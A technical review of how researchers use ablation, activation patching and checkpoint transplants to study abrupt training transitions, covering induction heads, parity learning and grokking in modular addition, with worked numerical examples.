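# Ablating and patching circuits in checkpoints before and after an abrupt training transition

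## The question and the tools

During training, a neural network sometimes gets no better at a task for thousands of steps and then becomes good at it within a short stretch. To find out what changed inside the network, researchers compare copies saved before and after the jump. They disable parts of each copy, or overwrite what those parts compute, and measure the effect on the ability. These methods come from mechanistic interpretability, the study of which internal computations produce a network's behaviour.

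In *Abrupt Learning in Transformers*, Gopalani, Lubana and Hu (2024) trained a small model to fill in missing numbers in a seven-by-seven grid. Every row in a grid is a mixture of the same two underlying rows, so the visible numbers constrain the missing ones. For about 15,000 steps, the model copied the numbers it was given and put roughly zero in every gap. Then its error fell sharply, although nothing in the training procedure had changed. By step 50,000, it filled the gaps more accurately than a standard mathematical method for the problem.

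The error curve alone does not show how the mechanism that fills the gaps at step 50,000 developed. It may already have been in place at step 14,000, doing part of the job too weakly to affect the score. Or training may have built it as the error fell, from parts that had done nothing similar before.

In a still smaller model, Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, tracked one part of the mechanism directly. The model's task was to add each neighbouring pair in a list of numbers, wrapping round at 17 as a clock does at 12. Gopalani and Hu knew which inputs each sum should draw on, so they could compute the share of the model's attention that fell on those inputs throughout training. It rose from near 0 to near 0.8, with a noticeable increase between steps 50 and 150, when the error was barely falling. Researchers call a quantity like this, computed at each checkpoint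 to track how far a mechanism has formed, a progress measure. This one suggests that the mechanism was partly formed before the error dropped sharply. But attention on the right inputs has no effect until later parts of the model use it, and researchers can't tell when that began by comparing the attention and error curves. They have to intervene on the model's parts to find out.

### Steps, checkpoints and transitions

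A neural network is a long formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights. In each training step, the network processes a batch of examples, and a program computes the loss, a single number that measures how wrong the outputs were. The program then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights at one step. In this report, a transition is a short stretch of training in which the loss or a measured ability changes abruptly.

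The spacing of checkpoints around the transition limits how precisely a change can be dated. Gopalani and colleagues examined their grid model at steps 4,000 and 50,000, so any difference between the two copies could have arisen at any point in those 46,000 steps, including long after the transition. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) used 200 checkpoints for each of twelve small language models, but only 14 or 15 for each of six large ones. Researchers without their own training runs often use Pythia, a public family of language models with 154 checkpoints per model size. According to *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026), these run from the random starting weights to the point where the model has trained on 300 billion tokens of text.

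### What the parts are

Nearly all the models in this literature are transformers, the design behind current chatbots. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which in text are words or pieces of words. At each token's position it keeps a running list of numbers, the residual stream. Layers of components read from that stream and add their results back into it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write one layer's work as a sum:

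$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \text{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Here $h_{\ell-1}$ is the stream as it enters layer $\ell$, and $h'_\ell$ is the stream after the attention part adds its output. Because each component adds to the stream, a researcher can subtract one component's contribution without changing the other terms at that point. Later components then take the altered stream as input.

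The attention part consists of several heads, which move information between positions. At each position, a head produces a "query" and compares it with a "key" at every position it has access to. The better the match, the more weight that position gets, and the head adds a weighted mix of information from those positions to the stream. The MLP, or feed-forward layer, transforms the information at each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the stream into logits, one score for each possible next token. A higher logit means the token is more probable.

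A circuit is a set of these components and the connections between them that together carry out a computation. The candidate mechanism is the circuit that a researcher proposes as the source of the ability that appeared at a transition.

### The induction circuit

The best-studied candidate mechanism in language models is a two-part circuit. If token A was followed by token B earlier in a text, a model with this circuit predicts B when A appears again. For example, after "Mrs" has twice preceded "Dursley", the model favours "Dursley" after the next "Mrs", and if the next name is "Potter", it predicts worse than it did before the circuit formed. Olsson and colleagues saw this change when they compared predictions from the start and end of a transition on the opening of *Harry Potter*.

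On the sequence A B … A, the circuit works like this:

1. At the position of B, a previous-token head attends one place back, to A, and adds to B's residual stream a record that A came just before.
2. At the second A, an induction head in a later layer produces a query that matches keys carrying the record "A came just before". The match is at B.
3. The induction head copies B's identity to the current position, which raises the logit for B.

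The order of the layers is essential because a head chooses where to attend by comparing the contents of two positions, and B's position contains no information about the token before it until an earlier head copies it there. An ordinary one-layer transformer therefore cannot form the circuit, and in Olsson and colleagues' experiments, one-layer models never did. The rule also works for any A and B, so researchers can test for it with repeated strings of random tokens, where memorised phrases don't help.

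Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, in a comment published with the paper, described a test of how complete this account is for two-layer models without MLPs. His group replaced each head's attention scores with an idealised version and compared the increase in loss with that from removing the head altogether. Exact attention to the previous token recovered 99% of the difference in loss for the first head. For the induction head, a simple matching rule recovered about 65%, and letting it match on two preceding tokens recovered another 10%. In those models, then, the account is nearly exact for the first head but leaves out part of what the induction head does.

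Olsson and colleagues found that induction heads formed early in training, roughly between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. During the same period, their models abruptly became better at using earlier text to predict later text.

### Removing a part

Ablation means removing a component's contribution and measuring what is lost. The usual variants differ in what they replace the contribution with, and the choice can change the result. Zero ablation uses zeros. Mean ablation uses the component's average output, which *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) computes over 20,000 samples, separately for each token position. Resample ablation uses the component's output on another, randomly drawn input.

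Uniform attention ablation is gentler. The head keeps running but spreads its attention equally over all positions, so it loses only its selectivity. Gopalani and colleagues did this to every head in the grid model at once, giving each of the 49 entries a weight of 1/49. At step 4,000, the error on missing entries was 0.2236 with or without the ablation. At step 50,000, the ablation raised the error from 0.0128 to 0.2183, about the level of the plateau. The heads had therefore become essential between those two steps. The early result is harder to interpret. The heads may have computed nothing useful, or later parts of the model may not yet have been able to use their output.

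A researcher also has to decide which of a head's effects to remove. Olsson and colleagues distinguished a full ablation, which removes everything a head contributes, from a "pattern-preserving" ablation, which removes its effect on what later heads output but keeps its effect on where they attend. They reported results for the second kind. The difference may be small for an induction head. But a previous-token head contributes to the induction circuit by changing where another head attends, so a pattern-preserving ablation would leave that contribution intact and make the head look unnecessary.

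The reverse experiment is the keep-only test: replace everything *except* the candidate mechanism with neutral values and see what the mechanism achieves alone. Barez and colleagues turn the pair into two scores. If $M$ is performance on the task and $S$ the candidate mechanism,

$$\text{necessity} = 1 - \frac{M(\text{model with } S \text{ ablated})}{M(\text{full model})}, \qquad \text{sufficiency} = \frac{M(\text{only } S \text{ active})}{M(\text{full model})}.$$

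A part of a model can be necessary for a behaviour without being sufficient to produce it. A sufficient part may also be unnecessary, because a duplicate elsewhere can preserve the behaviour when that part is removed. Barez and colleagues report that a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once, and that it typically explains 60–80% of the variation in behaviour.

### Swapping activations

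An activation is the value a component computes on a particular input. Ablating a head removes all the information in its activation, relevant or not. Activation patching is more selective. It replaces an activation in one run of the model with the corresponding activation from another run, usually on a prompt that differs in only one way.

Zhang and Nanda's *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) describes activation patching as three runs. The clean run uses the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in", and the researcher stores its activations. The corrupted run uses "The Colosseum is in". The patched run repeats the Colosseum prompt but replaces one component's activation with its stored Eiffel Tower value. If the output shifts towards "Paris", that component carried information about which landmark the prompt named. The result doesn't show whether the component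 also helps the model recognise English or expect a place name, because both prompts share those features.

To measure the lean, Zhang and Nanda recommend the logit difference, the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a chosen wrong one (here "Paris" minus "Rome"). They rescale it so that 0 means the patch did nothing and 1 means it restored the clean result in full:

$$\frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}{LD_{\text{clean}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

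A graded measure is especially useful around a transition, because all-or-nothing accuracy can jump while the underlying scores improve smoothly, and a half-formed mechanism may shift the logits well before it changes the top answer. At early checkpoints, though, the model may hardly distinguish the two prompts. The denominator used for rescaling is then close to zero and the ratio can take extreme values, so it is safer to report the unscaled difference.

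Patching can either restore or corrupt activations, and Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) stress in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that these are different experiments. Restoring, which they call denoising, puts a clean activation into a corrupted run to test whether that activation is sufficient to bring the behaviour back. Corrupting, or noising, puts a corrupted activation into a clean run to test whether the clean activation was necessary for the behaviour. Resample ablation is a form of corrupting.

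They illustrate this with logic gates. If an output requires two parts together, corrupting either one breaks the behaviour, but restoring only one has no effect because the other is still corrupted. If either part is enough alone, restoring one fully recovers the behaviour, while corrupting only one changes nothing. A researcher who only restores parts, or only corrupts them, can therefore miss some of the circuit.

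In patching, a component is "sufficient" if restoring its output recovers the answer, but this doesn't show that the component could produce the answer alone. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early head carries "Nobel" forward to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron combines the two words. Restoring the neuron's output is enough to recover "Prize" because the stored value already reflects the information the head carried. A keep-only test is stricter, since the parts it retains must compute the result themselves.

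Ordinary patching lets the change spread to every later component. Path patching confines it to one connection, from a sender to a receiver. In the version in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), the researcher runs the clean prompt with the sender's activation taken from the other prompt and all other attention heads frozen at their clean values, and records what the receiver computes under those conditions. A last clean run then uses that recorded value for the receiver, and the change in logit difference measures the connection. (The MLPs are free to respond, so influence that passes through them counts as direct.)

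The induction circuit is a natural target. In the other prompt, some token C replaces the first A. Patching only the path from the previous-token head to the induction head gives the induction head false information at B's position, namely that C came just before B. If the circuit works as described, the induction head should stop attending to B, and B's logit should fall.

### Why the finished model is not enough

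All of these operations work on a single checkpoint, and most researchers apply them to the last one. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, observe that most circuit analysis covers one model, often at one checkpoint, so it describes what the model computes but not why that computation developed.

A study of the final weights alone cannot determine when the mechanism formed. Two training runs could end with identical weights even if the induction circuit grew slowly over the whole plateau in one and formed during the drop in loss in the other. Every ablation and patch on the final weights would give the same result for both runs, because the results depend only on those weights. Barez and colleagues make the corresponding point about cause. Ablating an induction head in the final model shows that the behaviour depends on the head at that checkpoint, but not that the circuit's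 formation made the ability appear.

The inference fails in the other direction too. Olsson and colleagues argued that induction heads account for most of a model's use of earlier context, but they thought their case was stronger at the transition than at the end of training, because a model's internals could change a great deal while its score stayed constant. Some structures in a finished model may also be leftovers that had a function early in training and lost it. Naomi Saphra compared these to the human tailbone in *Interpretability Creationism*, published in The Gradient. She advised repeating any analysis at several checkpoints, including early ones, and added that watching training can't replace intervening when the claim is about causes.

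## What each possible result would show

Suppose a researcher finds the circuit behind an ability in a late checkpoint, ablates the same components in a checkpoint from before the transition, and sees no change. The obvious conclusion is that training had not yet built the circuit. But the early network could be in any of at least four states, and more than one of them would give this result:

- The mechanism is absent. The components that will later form it do nothing relevant to the task.
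- The mechanism is growing, but the score hides this. It already shifts the output towards the right answer, though too weakly for the score to register.
- One link is missing. Most of the parts exist, but their results cannot reach the output without the last one.
- A competing mechanism outweighs it. The circuit works, but another part of the network favours a wrong answer more strongly.

Ablation and the keep-only test need only one checkpoint each. A transplant needs two, because the researcher copies weights, attention patterns or activations from one checkpoint into another. Copying parts from the later checkpoint into the earlier one shows what the earlier network lacked. The researcher can also copy early parts into the later network, which shows whether those parts would already work with the rest of the network fully developed.

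| State before the transition | Ablation at the earlier checkpoint | Keep-only test at the earlier checkpoint | Later-to-earlier transplant | Earlier-to-later transplant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | No effect on any score | Chance performance | One finished part does nothing; the whole mechanism may work | The ability disappears, as under ablation |
| Growing but hidden | Logit difference falls a little; accuracy does not change | Weak, but above chance on a graded score | Each finished part brings some improvement | The ability weakens, but less than under ablation |
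| One link missing | No effect | Chance performance | The missing link alone produces the ability; other parts do nothing | Early copies of the other parts work; an early copy of the missing link does not |
| Outweighed by a rival | Logit difference falls a lot; accuracy does not change | Good performance | The finished mechanism adds little; the later, weaker version of the rival produces the ability | The early mechanism works about as well as the finished one |

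These predictions assume that each part reads and writes in the same directions at both checkpoints. If the directions differ, a transplant can fail even though the part works well in its own network. A successful transplant of the whole mechanism shows that the rest of the early network could already use it, but not how much of the mechanism already existed, because the transplant overwrites whatever was there before. Transplanting one part at a time is more informative.

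A network can also be in two of these states at once. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) found that a small network learning addition modulo 113 developed a general circuit while memorised answers still dominated its behaviour.

### A circuit below the threshold

Imagine nine checkpoints and a circuit that adds an amount *g* to the right answer's logit. At the first checkpoint *g* is 0, and it rises by 1 each time until it reaches 8. A rival mechanism adds 4 to the logit of one wrong answer at every checkpoint. If nothing else affects these two answers, the logit difference is *g* − 4, and the model answers correctly once *g* passes 4. (A tie counts as wrong here.)

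| *g* | Logit difference | Probability of the right answer | Accuracy lost through ablation | Logit difference lost through ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −3 | 0.05 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | −2 | 0.12 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | −1 | 0.27 | 0 | 3 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 4 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.73 | 100% | 5 |
| 6 | 2 | 0.88 | 100% | 6 |
| 7 | 3 | 0.95 | 100% | 7 |
| 8 | 4 | 0.98 | 100% | 8 |

With the circuit ablated, the logit difference is −4 and the answer is wrong at every checkpoint. A researcher who measures accuracy therefore sees no effect at the first five checkpoints and a total loss at the last four, and may conclude that the circuit appeared suddenly at the sixth. This is a floor effect, because the early model already gets the answer wrong and its accuracy cannot fall further. The logit difference shows the circuit's contribution from the second checkpoint onwards. A keep-only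 test would also show it from then, even if scored by accuracy, because the test removes the rival and the circuit alone gives the right answer as soon as *g* is 1.

The same accuracy curve could also appear if the circuit stayed constant and its rival weakened. For example, if the circuit adds 8 at every checkpoint while the rival's contribution falls from 12 to 4, the logit difference again climbs from −4 to 4, and accuracy jumps at the same checkpoint. In this case, ablating the circuit lowers the logit difference by 8 at every checkpoint, whereas the drop would get larger over training if the circuit were growing. Scoring the ablation by logit difference can therefore distinguish the two causes.

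For exploratory work, Heimersheim and Nanda recommend scores that are continuous and linear in the logits. Probability is continuous but not linear. In the table, the first unit of *g* raises the probability of the right answer by 0.03 and the fourth raises it by 0.23, although the circuit grew by the same amount each time. In a real experiment, Zhang and Nanda patched MLP layers in the language model GPT-2 XL and found that the last token of a prompt's subject looked much more important under probability than under logit difference. Heimersheim and Nanda still consider accuracy useful for confirming a finding, since whether the model gets the question right is often what matters.

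The larger dispute over thresholds concerns model size. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that abilities seem to appear suddenly in larger models because of the scores researchers choose. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) makes the argument for any smoothly rising quantity that a benchmark reports only as above or below a threshold. The arithmetic is the same whether the quantity rises with model size or with training time.

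All-or-nothing marking doesn't explain every jump in performance. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested intermediate checkpoints on two multiple-choice exams, MMLU and C-Eval, using two continuous scores, namely the probability of the right choice and the squared error of the predicted probabilities. Both scores began to improve only once the model's general training loss fell below a certain value. This is evidence against a marking artefact, but weaker evidence of an abrupt internal change, because steady growth in the logits can also produce a bend in a probability curve.

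*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared training runs that differed only in their random seed. The task was to add numbers longer than those seen in training, and the score was the largest loss on any single token of the answer. Even on this continuous score, the runs fell into separate clusters. Averaging such runs could produce a smooth curve that no single run followed, so it is worth testing a candidate mechanism in each run separately.

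### Two parts that multiply

A threshold can flatten an accuracy curve but can't account for a plateau in the loss. In the example above, the first unit of *g* would already lower the model's loss (the negative logarithm of the right answer's probability) from 4.02 to 3.05. Parts that depend on one another, however, can keep the loss nearly flat.

Suppose a network's output is *a* × *b*, the correct output is 1, and both factors reach 1 by the end of training. Before the transition, both are 0.2, so the output is 0.04. Setting *a* to zero lowers the output by only 0.04, even though *a* has already reached a fifth of its final strength. Patching *b* = 1 from the end of training into the early network raises the output to 0.2.

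If *b* is 0 instead, the output is 0 with or without *a*, so ablating *a* has no effect even if *a* is fully formed. Transplanting the finished *b* shows that *a* is formed, because the output becomes exactly *a*. Ablation measures what a part contributes to the network as it stands, while this transplant measures what the part could contribute if the rest were finished.

Likewise, ablating a fully formed previous-token head in the induction circuit would not change the induction score until an induction head used the previous-token head's output.

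The grid model of Gopalani and colleagues poses the same difficulty, since making its attention uniform at step 4,000 had no effect on the error. Error is a graded score, so a pass/fail threshold can't explain the lack of effect. Transplanting the later parts of the finished model behind the step-4,000 heads could help. If the error improved and the improvement depended on those heads, that would show they already computed something useful. No improvement would be harder to interpret, since the step-4,000 heads and the finished parts might be incompatible.

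Multiplication also slows training. If the loss is ½(1 − *ab*)², gradient descent changes *a* at a rate proportional to *b*(1 − *ab*), and *b* at a rate proportional to *a*(1 − *ab*), so both change slowly while they are small. If both start at 0.01 and training uses very small steps, the loss has fallen by only 2% by the time they reach 0.1. Over the next period of equal length, both reach about 0.71 and the loss falls by 75%.

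In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) intervened during training itself, prompted by a three-factor version of this model. They argue that mechanistic analyses of saved checkpoints give only correlational evidence about how circuits form. A transplant can show what an early network lacked, but not what caused the missing part to form during training.

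### Hidden progress in parity learning

Much of the support for the view that abrupt transitions conceal gradual growth comes from *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022). They trained networks on parities, a task that gives almost no credit for a partial solution. The input is a string of *n* values, each +1 or −1, and the label is the product of the values at *k* fixed, unknown positions. The product of the values at any other set of positions is uncorrelated with the label, so a learner that has found all but one of the right positions still does no better than chance if it answers with the product of the values at those positions.

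Most of the networks stayed near 50% error for a long time and then improved rapidly. Training was probably not wandering at random until it hit on the right positions, because a random search is as likely to succeed on its first try as on any later one, and Barak and colleagues saw no successes near the start in a million trials. The time to success also depended heavily on the starting weights and much less on which examples the network received. When they tracked the weights of a single neuron, those on the relevant positions grew throughout the plateau. The loss began to fall only once these weights exceeded all the irrelevant ones.

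They also proved that a plateau must occur in a simplified network, which multiplies *k* weighted sums. Each sum covers *n*′ = *n*/*k* inputs, one of them relevant. If all weights start at 1 and training proceeds in very small steps, the relevant weight *v* in each sum obeys

$$\frac{dv}{dt} = v^{k-1}.$$

For *k* = 3 the solution is *v* = 1/(1 − *t*), which becomes infinite at *t* = 1. The weight takes 90% of that time to grow from 1 to 10. Meanwhile the irrelevant inputs in the same sum add noise of typical size √*n*′, and the network stays close to guessing until *v* is comparable with that noise. Writing *T*(ε) for the time at which the error first falls to ε, Barak and colleagues showed that for *k* of at least 3

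$$\frac{T(0.49)}{T(0)} \ge 1 - O\!\left((n')^{1-k/2}\right).$$

For large *n*′, the network spends almost all of its training time at 49% error or worse. The relevant weights grow continuously during that time, at an accelerating rate. "Gradual" here means that the solution strengthens throughout the plateau, which is compatible with a very rapid finish.

Two observations by Barak and colleagues limit how far their result extends. On the same task, the error of very wide networks with polynomial activation functions fell from the beginning, without a plateau, so whether progress stays hidden depends partly on the choice of network. They also defined a progress measure loosely, as any function of the training state that helps predict the time left until success. They pointed out that, under this definition, a step counter qualifies for a program that works through a fixed list of guesses.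 A progress measure can therefore rise even when there is no partial mechanism.

### How large an effect must be

A graded score reveals smaller effects than accuracy does, including meaningless ones, because almost any damage to a network shifts its logits a little. A researcher therefore needs a noise floor, which is the range of effects produced by comparable ablations of parts outside the candidate mechanism. In the nine-checkpoint example, if those ablations change the logit difference by up to 0.5, the circuit stands out at *g* = 1. If they change it by up to 2, the circuit stands out only at *g* = 3, and its apparent start moves two checkpoints later. The floor may change during training, so the researcher needs to measure it at each checkpoint.

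Naidu, Wang and colleagues (2025) made this kind of comparison in *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks*. They trained transformers on ten tasks, including binary addition, and used linear probes (simple classifiers that read a value from the residual stream) to look for intermediate results such as the carry bit. On several tasks, the probes detected some of these results before the loss dropped, and the researchers called these early results "quiet features". They then removed the direction a probe had found and compared the damage with the damage from removing random directions.

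In the task of breadth-first search, a procedure for visiting every point in a graph, removing the representation of the queue of points still to visit raised the loss from 0.0011 to 0.128. Removing a random direction raised it about fourfold, to 0.0046 on average. Without that comparison, a rise of this size might have looked like evidence of a mechanism. In 16-bit addition, removing the carry raised the loss from less than a billionth to 0.03. Removing the representation of the next input bit had no noticeable effect, although probes could read it, which shows that a network can contain information its output doesn't depend on.

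Naidu and colleagues interpret the ablations as evidence that quiet features help cause the later drop in loss. The baseline losses make that hard to accept for the period before the drop. The addition model's loss was below a billionth, so it had already solved its task when they ablated it. The experiment shows that the carry mattered in the finished computation, but not whether it was already contributing during the plateau or still depended on another part of the computation that the model hadn't yet learned.

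### Spacing, time and scale

Widely spaced checkpoints make it hard to tell the order and pace of events, as well as when they happened. With only the first and last of the nine checkpoints, steady growth in *g* and a single jump would look the same. Showing that a circuit began to form before the ability appeared requires at least one checkpoint between the two events, and estimating the pace of growth requires several. Saving Gopalani and Hu's number-adding model only every 1,000 steps would have missed the whole early rise in its attention measure. If the training state and data order are still available, a researcher may be able to restart from the last checkpoint before the jump and save more often.

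The overall loss is a poor guide to where those extra checkpoints should go. Barez and colleagues note that most transitions are too small to show up in it, so a smooth loss curve is not evidence that no transition occurred. They describe finding such transitions by measuring a single capability at every checkpoint. Averaging within one task can also hide progress. During the plateau, Gopalani and Hu's model already got the first output right, which only required copying the first input, but it did poorly on the rest.

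Whether a change looks gradual also depends on the time axis. Researchers often plot training on a logarithmic scale, where steps 100 to 200 take up the same width as steps 50,000 to 100,000. On a logarithmic axis from step 1 to step 100,000, a change spread over the second half of training takes up 6% of the width and looks abrupt. A change between steps 10 and 1,000 takes up 40% of that axis but only 1% of a linear one.

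Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, asked whether transitions are visible without logarithmic rescaling. They trained a model with 3.6 million weights on Shakespeare and reported that the words it produced changed abruptly, even when plotted on a linear axis, with no matching change in the loss. One small model is weak evidence for their broader claim that such transitions are a general feature of language-model training.

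Whether a mechanism appears to form gradually depends on the score and the unit of time, so a claim that it did needs to name both. The order of events depends less on these choices. If ablating a circuit lowers the logit difference by more than the noise floor at a checkpoint where accuracy has not yet changed, the circuit was contributing first, whether time is measured in steps, tokens or their logarithms.

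## Removing a fully understood mechanism: modular addition

Ablations around a transition are easiest to interpret when researchers know exactly what the finished mechanism computes. They have come closest to this in small networks that do modular addition, where the sum wraps round at a fixed number. Nanda and colleagues worked out the circuit in one such network, then tested for it at checkpoints throughout training.

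The network goes through a delayed transition called grokking. It gets every training example right early on but fails on new examples for thousands of steps, then abruptly starts getting those right too. Alethea Power and colleagues first reported the effect in 2022.

The task is addition modulo 113. Given two numbers from 0 to 112, the network must output the remainder after dividing their sum by 113, so 100 and 50 make 37. Nanda and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest. Every training step used the whole training set, so one step is one epoch. They also applied weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. The network had memorised its training pairs by about epoch 1,400, but its test accuracy stayed low until around epoch 10,000, when it rose to nearly 100%. Without weight decay or some other form of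 regularisation, their networks did not grok.

### Addition as rotation

The finished network treats numbers as angles. For a frequency *k*, it places the number *a* at the angle *w*ₖ*a*, where *w*ₖ = 2π*k*/113. Adding two numbers then means adding two angles, and the wrapping at 113 comes for free because a full turn changes nothing. The computation has three stages:

1. The embedding, a table that gives each token its starting vector, supplies the sine and cosine of *w*ₖ*a* and *w*ₖ*b*.
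2. The attention heads and the MLP multiply these together to get the sine and cosine of *w*ₖ(*a* + *b*). They use the school identity cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y* and its counterpart for the sine.
3. For each possible answer *c*, the output weights combine the results into cos(*w*ₖ(*a* + *b* − *c*)) and add up the frequencies.

The logit for answer *c* is therefore approximately

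$$\text{logit}(c) \approx \sum_{k} \alpha_k \cos\big(w_k(a+b-c)\big), \qquad k \in \{14, 35, 41, 42, 52\},$$

where each α is a fitted constant. Every cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when *c* is the right answer. A single frequency separates the answers poorly. At *k* = 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 still scores 0.998, but at *k* = 35 the same answer scores −0.990, so the sum of the two counts strongly against it. Nanda and colleagues call the five frequencies in the sum the key frequencies.

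The formula explains 95% of the variance in the final network's logits. Replacing the logits with the formula's values lowered the test loss from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸. Removing the ten directions in the MLP's output that carry the sines and cosines of the key frequencies raised the loss to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 from giving all 113 answers equal probability.

### Keeping and removing the key frequencies

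With the circuit described this precisely, Nanda and colleagues could test any earlier checkpoint for it:

1. Run the checkpoint on all 12,769 pairs and record the 113 logits for each.
2. For each answer *c*, arrange its logits in a grid with *a* along one side and *b* along the other, and use a Fourier transform to write the grid as a sum of waves.
3. To get the restricted loss, set every wave to zero except the constant and those that make up the sine and cosine of *w*ₖ(*a* + *b*) at the key frequencies. To get the excluded loss, set only the key-frequency waves to zero and keep the rest.
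4. Convert the waves back into logits and compute the loss.

Restricted loss is a keep-only test of the key frequencies, and excluded loss is an ablation of them. Both act on the network's outputs and leave its heads and neurons unchanged. Nanda and colleagues computed excluded loss on the training pairs, which the network can get right by memory or by calculation. If removing the key frequencies raises the loss on these pairs, the network has begun to rely on calculation. Their definition of restricted loss does not specify a subset of pairs. The transform covers all pairs, and they compare the resulting curve with the test loss.

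They divided training into three phases:

| Phase | Epochs | Training loss | Test loss | Excluded loss | Restricted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | Falls | High | Falls | High |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Low and flat | High and flat | Rises | Begins to fall |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Low | Drops suddenly | Levels off | Keeps falling |

For 8,000 epochs in the middle of training, the training and test losses give little sign of change. But excluded loss rises, so the network's correct answers on training pairs depend increasingly on the Fourier circuit. During cleanup, the last phase, the sum of the squared weights drops sharply and the memorised answers fade. Test accuracy jumps in this phase, after the circuit has formed.

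Of the four states a network might be in before a transition, this evidence best fits a growing circuit outweighed by a competing mechanism. The circuit is already present, because removing it does damage, and the part these tests detect is already connected to the output, because they measure it in the logits. But on unseen pairs, the memorising part of the network also contributes to the logits, and its contribution is wrong and, for a long time, larger.

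The circuit formation and cleanup phases overlap. Restricted loss keeps falling during cleanup, and its curve bends when test loss begins to drop. The circuit was therefore still getting stronger while the memorized solution shrank, and the two curves don't show how much each change contributed to the sudden drop in test loss.

The same three phases appeared in four more runs with different random starting weights. All five runs finished memorising at about epoch 1,400, but the later phases began at different times. The four extra networks each used three or four key frequencies, and the set differed between networks.

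Other researchers have since described a similar cleanup in two-layer networks. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) divides grokking into three stages, during which weight decay removes the frequencies that the solution doesn't use.

### Why memorised answers give way

The curves of Nanda and colleagues show one mechanism replacing another, but they do not explain why this happens when the memorised answers are already correct. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) proposes a reason. A network can lower its training loss by making its correct logits larger, which normally takes larger weights, while weight decay shrinks the weights. The paper calls a circuit efficient if it produces large logits from small weights. If the general circuit is more efficient than the memorising one, training can lower the sum of the loss and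 the weight penalty by strengthening the general circuit and weakening the memorising one.

This produces a delay only if the general circuit is also slower to learn. Varma and colleagues checked this in a simulation with two fixed lookup tables, one right on all examples and the other right only on training examples. Each table had an adjustable strength that grew slowly from a small start because it was the product of two numbers. Grokking occurred when the general table was both more efficient and slower to learn. When they made the general table less efficient, its strength never grew. When both tables learned at the same speed, test loss fell along with training loss.

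The theory also predicts that below some critical dataset size, memorising should need less weight than generalising, because a memorising circuit needs more weight for each extra example and a general one doesn't. Varma and colleagues took a network that had grokked addition modulo 113 and continued training it on a small subset of the pairs. Below a certain subset size, its test accuracy fell back to near zero, which they call ungrokking. The strength of weight decay made almost no difference to that size. They also trained 200 networks on datasets slightly above their estimate of the critical size, where the two circuits should be about equally efficient. At least six of these ended with middling test accuracy after a late jump, including one that reached 83%.

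These experiments change which of the two circuits has the advantage, and test accuracy moves as predicted, so they do more than observe the circuits. They don't show when the general circuit formed, which is left to the checkpoint tests. Varma and colleagues acknowledge that the explanation is incomplete, because other researchers have seen grokking without weight decay. It also predicts a sharp jump only if there are no circuits of intermediate efficiency between pure memorising and full generalisation, and that condition is more plausible for modular addition than for language.

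### What the tests take from the finished network

Nanda and colleagues identified the key frequencies from the final network. An early checkpoint might have used other frequencies that later died out, and restricted loss would miss them. Choosing a circuit with hindsight creates this bias in general. *MINAR* (2026) found this kind of error in a network trained on the Bellman–Ford shortest-path method. The full network did well on test data after about 1,000 epochs, but the parts of its final circuit could not do so alone until about epoch 3,000. The working circuit at epoch 1,000 was much larger than the final one, and its extra parts were necessary at the time.

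Excluded loss can be computed without reference to the final network. Nanda and colleagues also removed each of the 56 possible frequencies in turn and took the largest resulting loss, and the curves looked broadly similar.

A more ambitious answer is to predict where the embedding will end up before training starts. *Grokking as a Subspace Search* (Jeong, Kim and Hwang, 2026) does this for tasks in which a network completes the multiplication table of a group, a set of elements with a rule for combining any two of them. Its main example is the group of 120 ways to rearrange five objects. The paper derives from the table alone which subspaces of the embedding could support an exact solution. The two smallest each have 16 of the 120 dimensions. In ordinary runs, the embeddings moved towards the predicted subspace long before test accuracy rose. This result can't be put down to hindsight, because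 the prediction didn't depend on a trained network. The theory is less specific for addition modulo 113, where any one of the 56 frequencies would qualify because each distinguishes all the numbers.

Another weakness of restricted loss is that the filter itself can produce some of the generalisation. For example, a network could be a pure lookup table that adds 20 to the right answer's logit on every training pair and outputs zeros for all other pairs. A wave in *a* + *b* has the same value for all pairs with the same sum, so extracting such waves averages the table's logits over those pairs, about 30% of which are training pairs. Keeping five of the 56 frequencies then leaves the right answer with a logit of roughly 20 × 0.3 × 10/113, or 0.5, on unseen pairs as well as training pairs. This would lower restricted loss only from 4.73 to about 4.2, but restricted accuracy could be high even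 though the network contained no circuit for addition.

This matters because Nanda and colleagues also use restricted accuracy as evidence that the network could generalise before it got rid of the noise. Their loss curves are safer evidence. Restricted loss stayed high while the network was memorising and later fell as excluded loss rose, which the lookup table would not produce.

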